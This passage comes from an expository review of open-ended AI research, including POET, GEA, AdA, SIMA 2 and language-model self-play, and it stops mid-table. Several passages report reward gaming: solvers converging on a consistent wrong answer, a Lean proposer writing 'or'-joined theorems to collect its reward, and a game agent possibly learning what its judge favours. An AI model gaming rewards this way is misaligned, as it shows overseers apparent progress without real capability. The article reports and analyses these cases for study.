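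The DGM's archive uses something like a minimal criterion, since it accepts any agent that runs and can still edit code. But each agent's score then determines how often it reproduces, while in Chromaria every creature that qualifies gets a turn to reproduce.

Group-Evolving Agents (GEA) comes closer to novelty search. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, describe each agent by which of a set of test tasks it solves. If two agents solve a and b tasks, and s of these are the same, the distance between them is

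d = 1 − s / √(a × b)

Two agents that each solve 20 tasks, 15 of them in common, are therefore 0.25 apart. An agent's novelty is its average distance from its four nearest neighbours, and GEA ranks potential parents by

performance × √novelty

An agent that solves 60 percent of tasks and has a novelty of 0.1 scores 0.19. One that solves 45 percent but has a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.225, so it ranks higher. An agent that solves no tasks scores zero, however novel it is.

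GEA picks the top two agents and pools their past code changes, their attempts at a task they failed, and the logs and results of those attempts. Each parent uses the whole pool to produce a child, so it can learn from the other parent's work. In the DGM, by contrast, an agent cannot use a discovery from another branch of the family tree.

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own version of the DGM, using the same models and the same number of new agents.

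| | GEA | DGM baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.0 percent | 56.7 percent |
| Polyglot | 88.3 percent | 68.3 percent |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best SWE-bench agent | 17 | 9 |
| Important tool improvements in the best agent, out of nine | 8 | 5 |

GEA's SWE-bench score rose from 20.0 percent, but not all of the rise came from better scaffolds, because the researchers switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. Comparing GEA with the baseline is fairer than comparing it with its own starting score, because the researchers made the same switch for both methods.

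GEA's results support sharing experience more strongly than selecting novel parents. The best agent from the DGM baseline lacked four tools, all of which DGM had discovered in other branches. Weng and colleagues did not run GEA without the novelty term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

GEA also defines novelty narrowly. An agent gets no novelty credit for solving the same tasks in a completely new way or for gaining a skill the tasks don't test. The measure distinguishes less between agents as a benchmark saturates. If two agents each solve 90 of 100 tasks, they must share at least 80, so they can be at most 0.11 apart. If both solve every task, the distance is zero.

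A MAP-Elites search over agents could use features that don't depend on the benchmark, such as how long an agent plans and how many attempts it makes. The main obstacle is cost. GEA's SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 for 60 agents, or roughly $217 each, so putting one agent in each cell of a 1,000-cell grid would cost at least $217,000. A four-by-four grid would need only 16 agents and cost about $3,500, and novelty search solved the hard maze with a grid that coarse.

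## Can a system generate environments that keep challenging it?

A search for new behaviour tends to run out of worthwhile discoveries if its environment never changes. Some researchers therefore build systems that generate new environments along with the agents that act in them. Clune considered generating environments the hardest of the three pillars of an AI-generating algorithm. Each new environment has to be hard enough to teach the agent something but easy enough for it to make progress.

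### Terrains and walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that keeps generating challenging environments for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker must cross terrain with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. It earns points mainly for moving forward and gets −100 if it falls. A terrain counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

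A short list of numbers describes each terrain, such as the range of its gap widths. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, whose controller is a small neural network. It then repeats five steps:

1. Pick terrains whose walkers score at least 200, and make randomly changed copies of them, for example with wider gaps.
2. Try a walker on each copy. Keep the copy if the walker scores between 50 and 300, which rules out terrains that are too hard or too easy.
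3. Rank the remaining copies by how much they differ from current and past terrains. Admit the most novel ones, each with its own walker.
4. Train every walker on its own terrain, by testing 512 slightly altered versions of its network and shifting the network towards those that scored well.
5. From time to time, test the walkers on each other's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, either immediately or after one round of training, a copy of the visitor takes over.

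In the experiments, POET kept up to 20 terrains active and removed the oldest to make room for new ones. The paper is not quite consistent about the third step, since in its account of the experiments POET admits the lowest-scoring copies when too many pass.

Minimal criterion coevolution, the earlier maze method, accepts a new maze only if some agent can already solve it. POET also accepts terrains that no walker can cross yet, as long as some walker makes a reasonable start.

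The transfers in the fifth step can produce stepping stones nobody would have planned. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle in a crouch. Its copy on a terrain with small stumps often stumbled, and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing walker back to the flat ground, where it reached a score of 349 after more training. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET solved no terrains in the hardest of their three classes, where the widest gaps are at least twice as wide as in a standard hard version of the task.

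### Would a more direct method work as well?

To test whether POET's detours were necessary, the researchers trained new walkers from scratch on five terrains that POET had created and solved. They used the same training algorithm and made five attempts per terrain. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the required 230. The new walkers typically learned to stop in front of a dangerous obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. The score was deceptive in the same way as the straight-line distance in Lehman and Stanley's mazes.

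Another experiment used a simple curriculum. A walker started on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, some obstacles became slightly larger, until they matched the target terrain. This often worked for targets in the easiest class but fell well short in the two harder ones.

These comparisons favour POET somewhat. The other methods had to solve particular terrains, while POET could solve whichever ones it reached. The curriculum received as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of ancestors leading to the target, but POET also trained walkers on many other lines. A whole POET run, with 20 active terrains and 25,200 iterations, takes about 500,000 training steps. The experiments show that POET can find solutions these simpler methods miss, but not that it reaches a chosen goal efficiently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching one.

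### A better way to draw terrains

The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of numbers that described the obstacles with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections, so terrains start out simple and can become more and more detailed. In theory, such networks can produce any landscape.

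But these terrains have no listed gap widths or stump heights to compare, so POET needed a new way to measure novelty. The new measure treats two terrains as different if the walkers rank differently on them. The system tests all current and archived walkers on a terrain, caps extremely high and low scores, and converts the results into ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two terrains is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks. POET then calculates novelty as novelty search does, using the five nearest neighbours.

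Suppose there are three walkers, one fast, one average and one that wastes energy by walking with a leg raised. On flat ground, their ranks are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A gentle slope leaves the order unchanged, so its distance from flat ground is zero, however different it looks. On a terrain with high stumps, the raised leg becomes an advantage and the order reverses. The distance from flat ground is then

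√[(0.5 − (−0.5))² + (0 − 0)² + (−0.5 − 0.5)²] = √2 ≈ 1.41

This removes much of the manual work in novelty search, because nobody has to decide which features of a terrain matter. People still have to decide how to score a walker. The general measure also needed about 82 percent more computation than the handmade one to produce equally varied and difficult terrains of the old kind.

### Counting new challenges

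An open-ended system has no final goal, so its designers need some other way to tell whether it is still getting anywhere. Wang and colleagues count the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A terrain adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When it first appears, it is neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers produced so far in the run, including archived ones.
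- The system eventually solves it.

The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000.

The original POET most likely stopped generating new challenges because of its terrain encoding. Enhanced POET also has a new novelty measure and a stricter rule for transfers, but when tested separately with the old encoding, each changed how much computation the search used, not how difficult the terrains became.

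The later slowdown occurs instead because harder terrains take longer to solve, so walkers take longer to reach the score at which their terrains can reproduce. More computation would help, but a run already took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Even with more computation, Wang and colleagues expect the count to flatten eventually, because the walker's body limits what it can cross. They describe the algorithm itself as "arguably unbounded", but nobody can test that claim in a world this simple.

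A rising ANNECS count doesn't necessarily mean the walkers are gaining generally useful skills. They tend to specialize in their own terrains, so a new arrangement of bumps might trip all of them and count as a new challenge once one learns to cross it. ANNECS is therefore more useful for detecting that a system has stalled than for showing that its progress matters.

### Choosing tasks by regret

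POET's limits of 50 and 300 points are a rough way to find suitable terrains, since a low score could mean that a terrain is impossible or that the walker is bad. Unsupervised environment design, in which a system creates or selects its own training environments, often uses regret to separate these cases:

regret = best achievable return − agent's return

The return is the total reward an agent collects in an environment. Here is an invented example with three mazes:

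| Maze | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A few walls | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that selects mazes for the agent's lowest return would choose a sealed maze, where there is nothing to learn, while one that selects for the highest regret would choose a maze with a few walls.

Nobody knows the best achievable return in a new maze. PAIRED, the method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), estimates it by training a second agent, called the antagonist, in the same environments. A third component learns to design environments that maximize the antagonist's lead over the first agent, while the first agent learns to reduce that lead.

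If the antagonist earns 7 in the maze with a few walls, the estimated regret is 7 − 3 = 4, a little below the true value. But if the antagonist also earns only 3, the estimate is zero, and the system gets no reward for choosing a maze that could teach both agents a lot. PAIRED therefore avoids impossible tasks, but it may also avoid possible ones that neither agent has begun to master.

### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

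*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied regret to a far larger range of tasks. Its agent, AdA, acts in a 3D simulator called XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind, 2021) used an earlier version of XLand and also changed the training tasks in response to the agent's behaviour.

An XLand task combines a world, which is a layout of ground and objects, with a game, which is a goal and a set of rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube whenever the two come close together. The simulator can hide some of the rules, so AdA has to experiment. It gets up to six attempts at each training task and can remember the earlier ones.

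The system keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. It bases the estimate on errors in AdA's own predictions, so it doesn't need a second agent. AdA sometimes trains on tasks from the archive. Otherwise, the system tries a random new task, which replaces the archive's lowest-ranked task if its estimated regret is higher. AdA learned much more this way than from tasks picked uniformly at random. The tasks also became more complex during training, although the method does not reward complexity directly.

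AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did on 30 test tasks written by people. But its novelty levelled off after about a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to limits in the task space and the size of AdA's network. They conclude that AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended if it were given ten times as much computation.

The Adaptive Agents Team's experiments are consistent with both causes. Larger networks did better, and so did agents trained on 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million. The larger network gained more from the extra tasks, so the two causes interact.

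The 25 billion tasks are less varied than they sound, because they combine 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, all built from the same kinds of objects and rules. People could solve one test task that AdA could not, which required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation almost never occurs in XLand, and adding billions more tasks from the same generator would do little to fix that.

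### Practice in games and generated worlds

A foundation model can suggest tasks that no designer has built into a simulator. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) applies this approach to an agent that plays video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of the language model Gemini, trained mostly on recordings of people playing. In an unfamiliar game, a second Gemini model sets a task based on the current situation, and a third scores a video of the agent's attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trains on these scored attempts to improve.

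The first test used a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that was not in the agent's training data. The tasks included gathering berries and putting out a campfire. The agent initially reached the success threshold of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players.

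Gemini's scores guided the training and measured the result, so some of the gain could come from learning what Gemini rewards. The researchers had adjusted the scoring prompt to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces but does not remove this risk.

The next experiment is more convincing because the game provides a check on the agent's progress. Gemini now set the tasks, with instructions to focus on skills that help a player advance, and returned to skills the agent was weak at. The trained agent then got much further in the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour. People told it what to do during this final test, so the test shows that the agent had learned new skills, but not that it could plan its own progress.

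SIMA 2 also practised in worlds generated by Genie 3. Genie 3 is a world model, a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action, so it can serve as a simulator without anyone programming one. The agent trained on tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores on many of them rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes.

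The SIMA Team calls this a preliminary step. The researchers split the worlds and tasks into training and test groups beforehand, so the worlds did not get harder as the agent improved. The experiments did not show where such a loop would stall. The agent's short memory and trouble with long tasks could well stall the loop before Genie 3 runs out of scenes.

### Environments written as code

A language model can also program the environments, which avoids relying on a fixed set of obstacles. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent called SimCoder builds 3D worlds in the game engine Unreal Engine 5. Automatic checks test for physical errors, such as overlapping objects, and a vision model assesses whether the scene matches the request. In one example, SimCoder built a maze with five collisions and no clear path. It then removed the extra containers and saved the procedure as a reusable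 skill.

SimCoder then turns each scene into a navigation task with a reachable goal, and a second agent practises on it. SimCoder makes the next worlds harder when that agent's success rate levels off and easier when the agent struggles. SimCoder's model stays frozen, as in most self-rewriting agents, and the system improves by accumulating tools and written instructions.

This adaptive training raised the success rate by 40 percentage points over an untrained agent and by 18 points over an agent trained on fixed environments. Adapting the environments therefore accounts for nearly half of the total gain. But every task involved finding a place or an object, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method would keep producing new kinds of challenge.

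The generator's quality is another limit. SimCoder builds worlds from text descriptions. With Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models, its worlds scored 0.99 out of 1 for avoiding collisions but only 0.63 for matching the description. A model that cannot reliably build the world described will also have trouble making that world harder in a particular way.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also presents a curriculum of environments written as code and reports better results on a benchmark where standard training fails. OMNI-EPIC, an earlier system, uses a language model to judge whether a new environment is interesting.

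An agent's success is easier to check in an environment written in code than in one generated by a world model. *Agent World Model* (2026), despite its name, describes 1,000 coded environments, each with a database, for agents that use software tools. After an attempt, a program compares the database with its earlier state, and a language model uses the result to help judge whether the agent did the task. In an online shop, for instance, the program could confirm that the agent had cancelled the right order. Genie 3 has no such record to check, so a model has to judge SIMA 2's attempts from video. World models can, however, show scenes that would be very hard to program.

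### The cost for self-rewriting agents

A programming language can describe almost any environment, so a self-rewriting agent that generated its own tasks in code would not face the limit that stopped the original POET. It would probably run out of computing power long before it ran out of new environments to describe.

Enhanced POET keeps 40 terrains active and tests each walker on the other 39, for 1,560 tests in total. It does this every 25 iterations, or 2,400 times in a full run. These tests take little compute for a small network in a two-dimensional world. With a coding agent that costs $7.23 per task, the price of GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE, one round would cost about $11,300 and a full run about $27 million. That excludes the cost of improving the agents and of testing new tasks for difficulty and novelty.

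A practical version would have to test far fewer combinations of agents and tasks, perhaps by using a model to predict which transfers are worth trying. It would probably miss some unexpected transfers, like the one where the walker learned to stand up among the stumps. SimWorld Studio avoids most of the computation by training a single agent and adjusting the difficulty to its success rate, but it loses the parallel branches that made POET's transfers possible.

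## Can a language model set itself useful problems?

Language models can also practise without a simulated world. In proposer-solver training, one model writes problems in words or code, and the same model or another one tries to solve them. Reinforcement learning trains both the proposer and the solver by adjusting model weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. The solver earns rewards for correct answers and the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves.

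This kind of self-improvement changes the model's weights and usually leaves the scaffold unchanged. The loop can run without a benchmark, but it needs a way to decide which problems are worth setting and which answers are right.

### Problems that Python can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model in both roles without any problems written by people. Every problem involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program adds the two largest numbers in a list, the input is [3, 1, 5] and the output is 8. The solver then faces one of three kinds of task:

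- In deduction, it sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that fits. [3, 1, 5] is correct, but so is [8, 0].
- In induction, it sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and writes a program that must also work on the hidden half.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output. For induction, the proposer writes new inputs and a description for an existing program. The system rejects programs that crash or use certain risky packages. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because a random program has no single right answer. Python also checks the solver's answers, so the model doesn't have to supply the correct answer to its own problem.

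The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, each prompt to the proposer included a few problems it had written earlier and an instruction to write something different.

With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, this training raised the average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. The maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although the model had practised only on code. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 curated maths problems, averaged 48.6 percent, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B rather than the coding version. Starting from the general version, Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8 percent, so its lead over training on human data depended partly on a better starting model.

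Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The smallest model also seemed to stop improving on tasks like those it practised, while the larger ones continued. Zhao and colleagues say the method uses zero data, but this refers only to the training problems. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, and people chose Python and the three kinds of task.

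### How hard should a problem be?

Let p be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. In Absolute Zero, the proposer earns 1 − p if p is strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a different formula as the main part of the proposer's reward:

1 − 2|p − 1/2|

| Value of p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
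| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Absolute Zero's formula favours problems the solver can only just solve. R-Zero's favours problems of medium difficulty, and penalises a problem equally for being somewhat too hard or somewhat too easy. Both are meant to avoid impossible and trivial problems, as regret-based methods are when they choose environments.

The argument for problems of medium difficulty rests on how these systems usually train the solver. They compare several attempts at the same problem, then make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If every attempt gets the same result, the solver has nothing to learn from. When the solver's chance of success is p, the variance of the results is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 1/2 but only 0.11 when p is 1/8 or 7/8, so problems of medium difficulty give the most contrast between attempts.

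In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the reward formulas within one system, keeping the rest of the training the same. With Absolute Zero's reward, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2 percent on maths and 30.8 percent on general reasoning. With R-Zero's, it averaged 50.0 and 33.9. Their own reward, which also peaks at p = 1/2, did slightly better, at 50.6 and 35.0. These results favour rewarding problems of medium difficulty, but they come from one comparison on one model.

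The formulas differ less in practice than they do in the table because the system has to estimate p from a few attempts. If the true success rate is 1/8 and the solver tries eight times, it has a 34 percent chance of failing every time, in which case the proposer earns nothing. The expected reward under Absolute Zero's formula is therefore 0.875 − 0.34, or about 0.53, which is hardly more than the 0.50 for a problem that the solver gets right half the time.

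### When the model marks its own answers

R-Zero's problems are maths questions in ordinary language, so Python cannot check the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The p in R-Zero's formula therefore measures how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are right. If six of the ten attempts give the same wrong answer, the question looks ideally difficult, and the solver is then trained to repeat that answer.

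Huang and colleagues start with two copies of the same model, a proposer and a solver, and train them in turn. The system keeps only questions on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. It also penalizes the proposer for repetition. If a quarter of the questions in a batch resemble one another, the reward for each of those questions falls by 0.25.

Three rounds of training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 42.6 to 49.9 percent on seven maths benchmarks and from 26.3 to 31.2 percent on three general reasoning benchmarks. Questions from an untrained proposer raised the maths average to 45.0 percent, so about a third of that gain did not require training the proposer.

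After that, the scores fell. In a longer run, the same model's maths average dropped from 49.1 percent after three rounds to 46.5 percent after four. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline after the first round.

Wrong labels are a plausible cause. The researchers checked samples of questions against GPT-4o's answers and found that the share of correct labels fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third. The reward probably contributes to this drop because it favours questions to which the solver gives inconsistent answers, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions.

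But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. In a second check, with Gemini as the judge, the smallest model began to decline when about 71 percent of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model on its own output also reduces its variety and amplifies its biases. Repetition did some harm in their system, since removing the penalty for it lowered the maths average by 3.3 points. In their survey, Chen and colleagues note that language models that talk to themselves for many turns similarly drift towards the same few states, whatever the topic.

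### Filtering matters more than the reward

Most attempts to prevent such collapses adjust the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of problems admitted to the training set matters more than the reward. Their solver predicted the output of Python programs, as in Absolute Zero's deduction task. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran without errors and gave the same output twice, while other runs admitted almost any program. The team also varied whether the solver earned its reward for correct answers or only for consistent ones.

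The model was right about 14 percent of the time before training. With the filter, accuracy rose to 71 percent when the model was rewarded for correct answers and 67 percent when it was rewarded for agreement. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 percent under every reward tested.

The collapse had two causes. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward. Solvers rewarded for correctness failed because the training set filled up with programs whose output depended on chance, which made the answers marked as correct unreliable. In a small artificial language where every program has exactly one output, rewarding correctness no longer led to collapse, even without the filter, but rewarding agreement still did.

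Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice from test scores alone. When the filter let through 5 percent of the bad programs, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test problems held up until the leak was much larger. The filter kept training stable, but Pu and colleagues found that progress still levelled off because the proposer could invent only so many new problems.

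### Planting and repairing bugs

Small Python puzzles are far from the work that coding agents do. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, give a reason to move beyond them: a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn everything about Python but would never learn what real software projects contain.

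Their system therefore gives a model a real project with its code and dependencies, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests. In one role, the model works out how to run the tests, plants a bug and weakens the tests so they no longer detect it. The system confirms that the bug breaks tests that used to pass. It also restores each changed file separately to check that every change contributes to the bug.

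In the other role, the model repairs the project. It sees which tests the repaired code must pass, but no written description of the bug. The system first deletes the project's version history so the model cannot look up the original code. If a repair fails, the resulting code becomes a new, more complicated bug for another attempt.

A valid bug that the solver fixes in only some of its attempts earns the proposer 1 − 1.8p, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The reward is 0.775 when p is 1/8, 0.1 when p is 1/2 and −0.575 when p is 7/8, so it favors hard problems even more strongly than the reward in Absolute Zero does.

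Self-play improved a 32-billion-parameter model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it also scored higher than a version trained on the same projects with bug reports and tests from people. Both benchmarks are good tests of transfer because they describe problems in ordinary language, unlike the self-play training.

The instructions for planting bugs clearly affected how much the model learned. When Wei and colleagues asked only for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1. It learned more when they told it to remove substantial pieces of code, and most when it also undid past changes from the project's history. Rewarding the proposer according to p was barely better than rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues think a single noisy number contains too little information about what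 makes a bug hard. Continuing to create bugs did help, since a solver trained only on bugs from earlier runs did worse.

### Difficult but useless

A problem can be valid, new and hard without teaching the solver anything. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a coding model attempt 63 planted bugs four times each. The model failed all four attempts on 47 bugs and succeeded in all four on three. Only 13 bugs, about a fifth, produced the mix of successes and failures that the training method needs.

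A stronger model with frozen weights solved 17 of the 47 apparently hopeless tasks at least once. SWE-growth uses such a model as a teacher. If the student always fails to fix a bug and the teacher fixes it at least half the time, the student learns from the teacher's repairs. The student then tries again, and reinforcement learning continues on bugs that it now fixes sometimes, but less often than the teacher. The proposer earns a reward only for bugs that are useful in one of these two ways.

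Liang and colleagues also ran their own version of Self-play SWE-RL from the same starting model. The scores are percentages of tasks solved after the final round. No method trained on TerminalBench's command-line tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Self-play SWE-RL with the teacher's repairs | 29.9 | 14.7 |
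| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| The teacher itself | 38.5 | 42.1 |

Self-play alone gained just 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, about as much as the score varied between repeated evaluations. The original experiment gained 7.8 points with a different model and training setup, so the smaller gain doesn't refute that result, but it does suggest that the method is sensitive to the conditions. SWE-growth did better, though its student still scored well below the teacher. The experiment shows that a weaker model can catch up faster, but it doesn't show that the strongest model could improve this way with nobody to learn from.

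In long runs, the proposer can also learn to game its reward. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They rewarded a proposer for theorems that the solver could prove only sometimes. It began writing long statements that joined many unrelated claims with "or". Eventually more than 80 percent of its theorems had this form, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the 3,323 human-derived target theorems. The proposer's statements were hard enough to earn the reward but did little to help the system prove the targets.

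In the proposed solution, the proposer is given a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, called the guide, scores the new theorem on its relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward is multiplied by that score.

The guide kept the theorems short and natural, but it raised the projected final share of target theorems proved only from 65.5 to 67.1 percent, and the projections could be off by about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer an unproved target mattered more. With neither the targets nor the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary training on the target theorems. A frozen proposer helped, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that proposer could write.

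After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model could prove in four attempts at each. The small model had trained on those same theorems repeatedly, so the comparison does not show that it was better at mathematics. Training on the targets alone left 1,346 theorems unproved, and the full system eventually proved almost 10 percent of them. This shows that self-made problems can serve as stepping stones to hard ones, although people still had to supply the targets.

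### Bringing in outside material

In SPICE, the proposer reads a passage from a document, such as one about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon, and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. Working from a document gives the proposer knowledge the solver may lack, and makes the model less likely to invent both a question and a false answer.

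Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later it generated a problem about an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses, in which the solver had to use the ratios to calculate the planet's distance from its star.

Liu and colleagues tested SPICE on eleven maths and reasoning benchmarks. It raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8 to 44.9 percent, while R-Zero raised it to 39.5 and Absolute Zero to 40.7. The average reached 43.0 when a much larger model wrote the questions without learning from the solver's results. SPICE also had the highest average with three other starting models.

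In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9 percent with documents and 40.7 without, so the documents account for a useful part of the improvement, but not most of it. Maths documents helped most with maths, and general documents helped most with general reasoning. People selected the 20,000 documents, so the range of problems is wider than it would be without them but still limited. *Dr. Zero* (2026) replaces a fixed collection with a search engine, which the proposer uses to write questions and the solver uses to answer them.

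These results fit the explanation that self-play stalls when it produces more data without giving the solver anything more to learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, and they recommend seeking information from outside the loop and increasing the model's capacity as the problems grow.

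For software, the outside material can be a small set of real bugs. Tests can confirm that a planted bug breaks a program, but not that a programmer would make such a mistake. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes how self-made bugs gradually become unrealistic. Its method rewards the proposer for bugs that resemble the reference set and mixes the reference bugs into the solver's training. On average, this raised the share of bugs fixed by 7.0 percentage points over ordinary self-play. The gain was 11 points on bugs written by language models but only 3.4 on bugs made by people.

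A more direct approach is to measure whether training on a problem would change the solver in a useful way. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) summarize the solver's past successes and failures as written lessons, which the proposer uses to write tasks that target the solver's weaknesses. They then calculate how training on each new task would change the solver's weights, and compare this with the change from training on a set of trusted tasks. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they conflict. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses a similar reward for both code and theorem proving.

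Socratic-SWE raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.6 to 50.4 percent in three rounds. An adapted version of Self-play SWE-RL reached 47.0 percent with the same number of training tasks. Xiao and colleagues used a larger model to write the lessons, so the solver did not improve entirely on its own. The trusted tasks also bring back a fixed target, because the proposer can write any problem but is rewarded most for those that prepare the solver for tasks chosen in advance.

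### Do better models write harder problems?

For self-play to continue, the proposer has to improve along with the solver. In SPICE it did, at least for a while. When later versions of the proposer wrote questions for a solver frozen early in training, the solver's success rate fell from 55 to 35 percent.

In *SWE-Duel*, Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among finished models with no further training. Each agent adds a feature to a real project and hides a bug in it, and another agent reviews the code without being told about the bug. Within one family of models, the newest version's bugs beat a fixed opponent 42.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for older versions. But writing hard problems and solving them are partly separate skills. GPT-5.5 was the best at repairs, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the bugs that opponents most often missed.

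To rule out impossible tasks, Minn and colleagues accept a bug only if a fresh session of the agent that planted it can find and fix it. This means no task can be too hard for that agent to solve. Absolute Zero avoids this limit because Python can run a program whose output the proposer could not have predicted. But the proposer still gets no reward for a problem that the solver never gets right, so training does not encourage problems far beyond the solver's ability.

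## Can a machine learn what is interesting?

A task can be new, solvable and of the right difficulty but still not be worth learning. A robot that can kick a ball into a goal could practise with the goal ten centimetres further to the left, then twenty, and so on forever. Each version would take a little practice, so a difficulty filter would accept it, and a novelty filter might too. A system that generates its own tasks therefore needs a way to tell which ones matter. Researchers have tried formulas, language models and, in mathematics, evolved scoring programs.

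### Interest as progress

An older idea is that a task is interesting while the learner is getting better at it. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) asked whether a machine could have a drive to explore like a child's. Their mechanism makes a robot seek out situations in which its predictions are improving, so it stops seeking out what it can already predict or cannot learn to predict. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues reported that a physical robot with this drive moved on to more complex activities without anyone planning the order.

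Schmidhuber (2008) puts a similar idea in terms of compression, which means storing the same data in less space, in *Driven by Compression Progress*. Suppose an observer sees the first thousand square numbers and stores each one in 20 bits, for a total of 20,000 bits. Once the observer notices the rule, a description of perhaps 100 bits is enough. The saving of 19,900 bits is the compression progress, and it measures how interesting the list was. Seeing the list again saves nothing more, and random numbers save nothing because they have no rule to find.

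For tasks that an agent either completes or fails, learning progress is the recent change in its success rate. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) found this a reliable way to choose training tasks for an agent in the game Minecraft. A later version, from the OMNI system described below, first corrects for luck:

q = (p − r) / (1 − r)

Here p is the agent's success rate and r is the success rate of an agent that acts at random. The system keeps a recent average of q, called a, and a slower average, b, that lags behind it. Then

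learning progress = |f(a) − f(b)|, where f(x) = 0.9x / (0.1 + 0.8x)

The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting. Some invented cases show how it works:

| Task | Recent average a | Slower average b | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
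| Half learned | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
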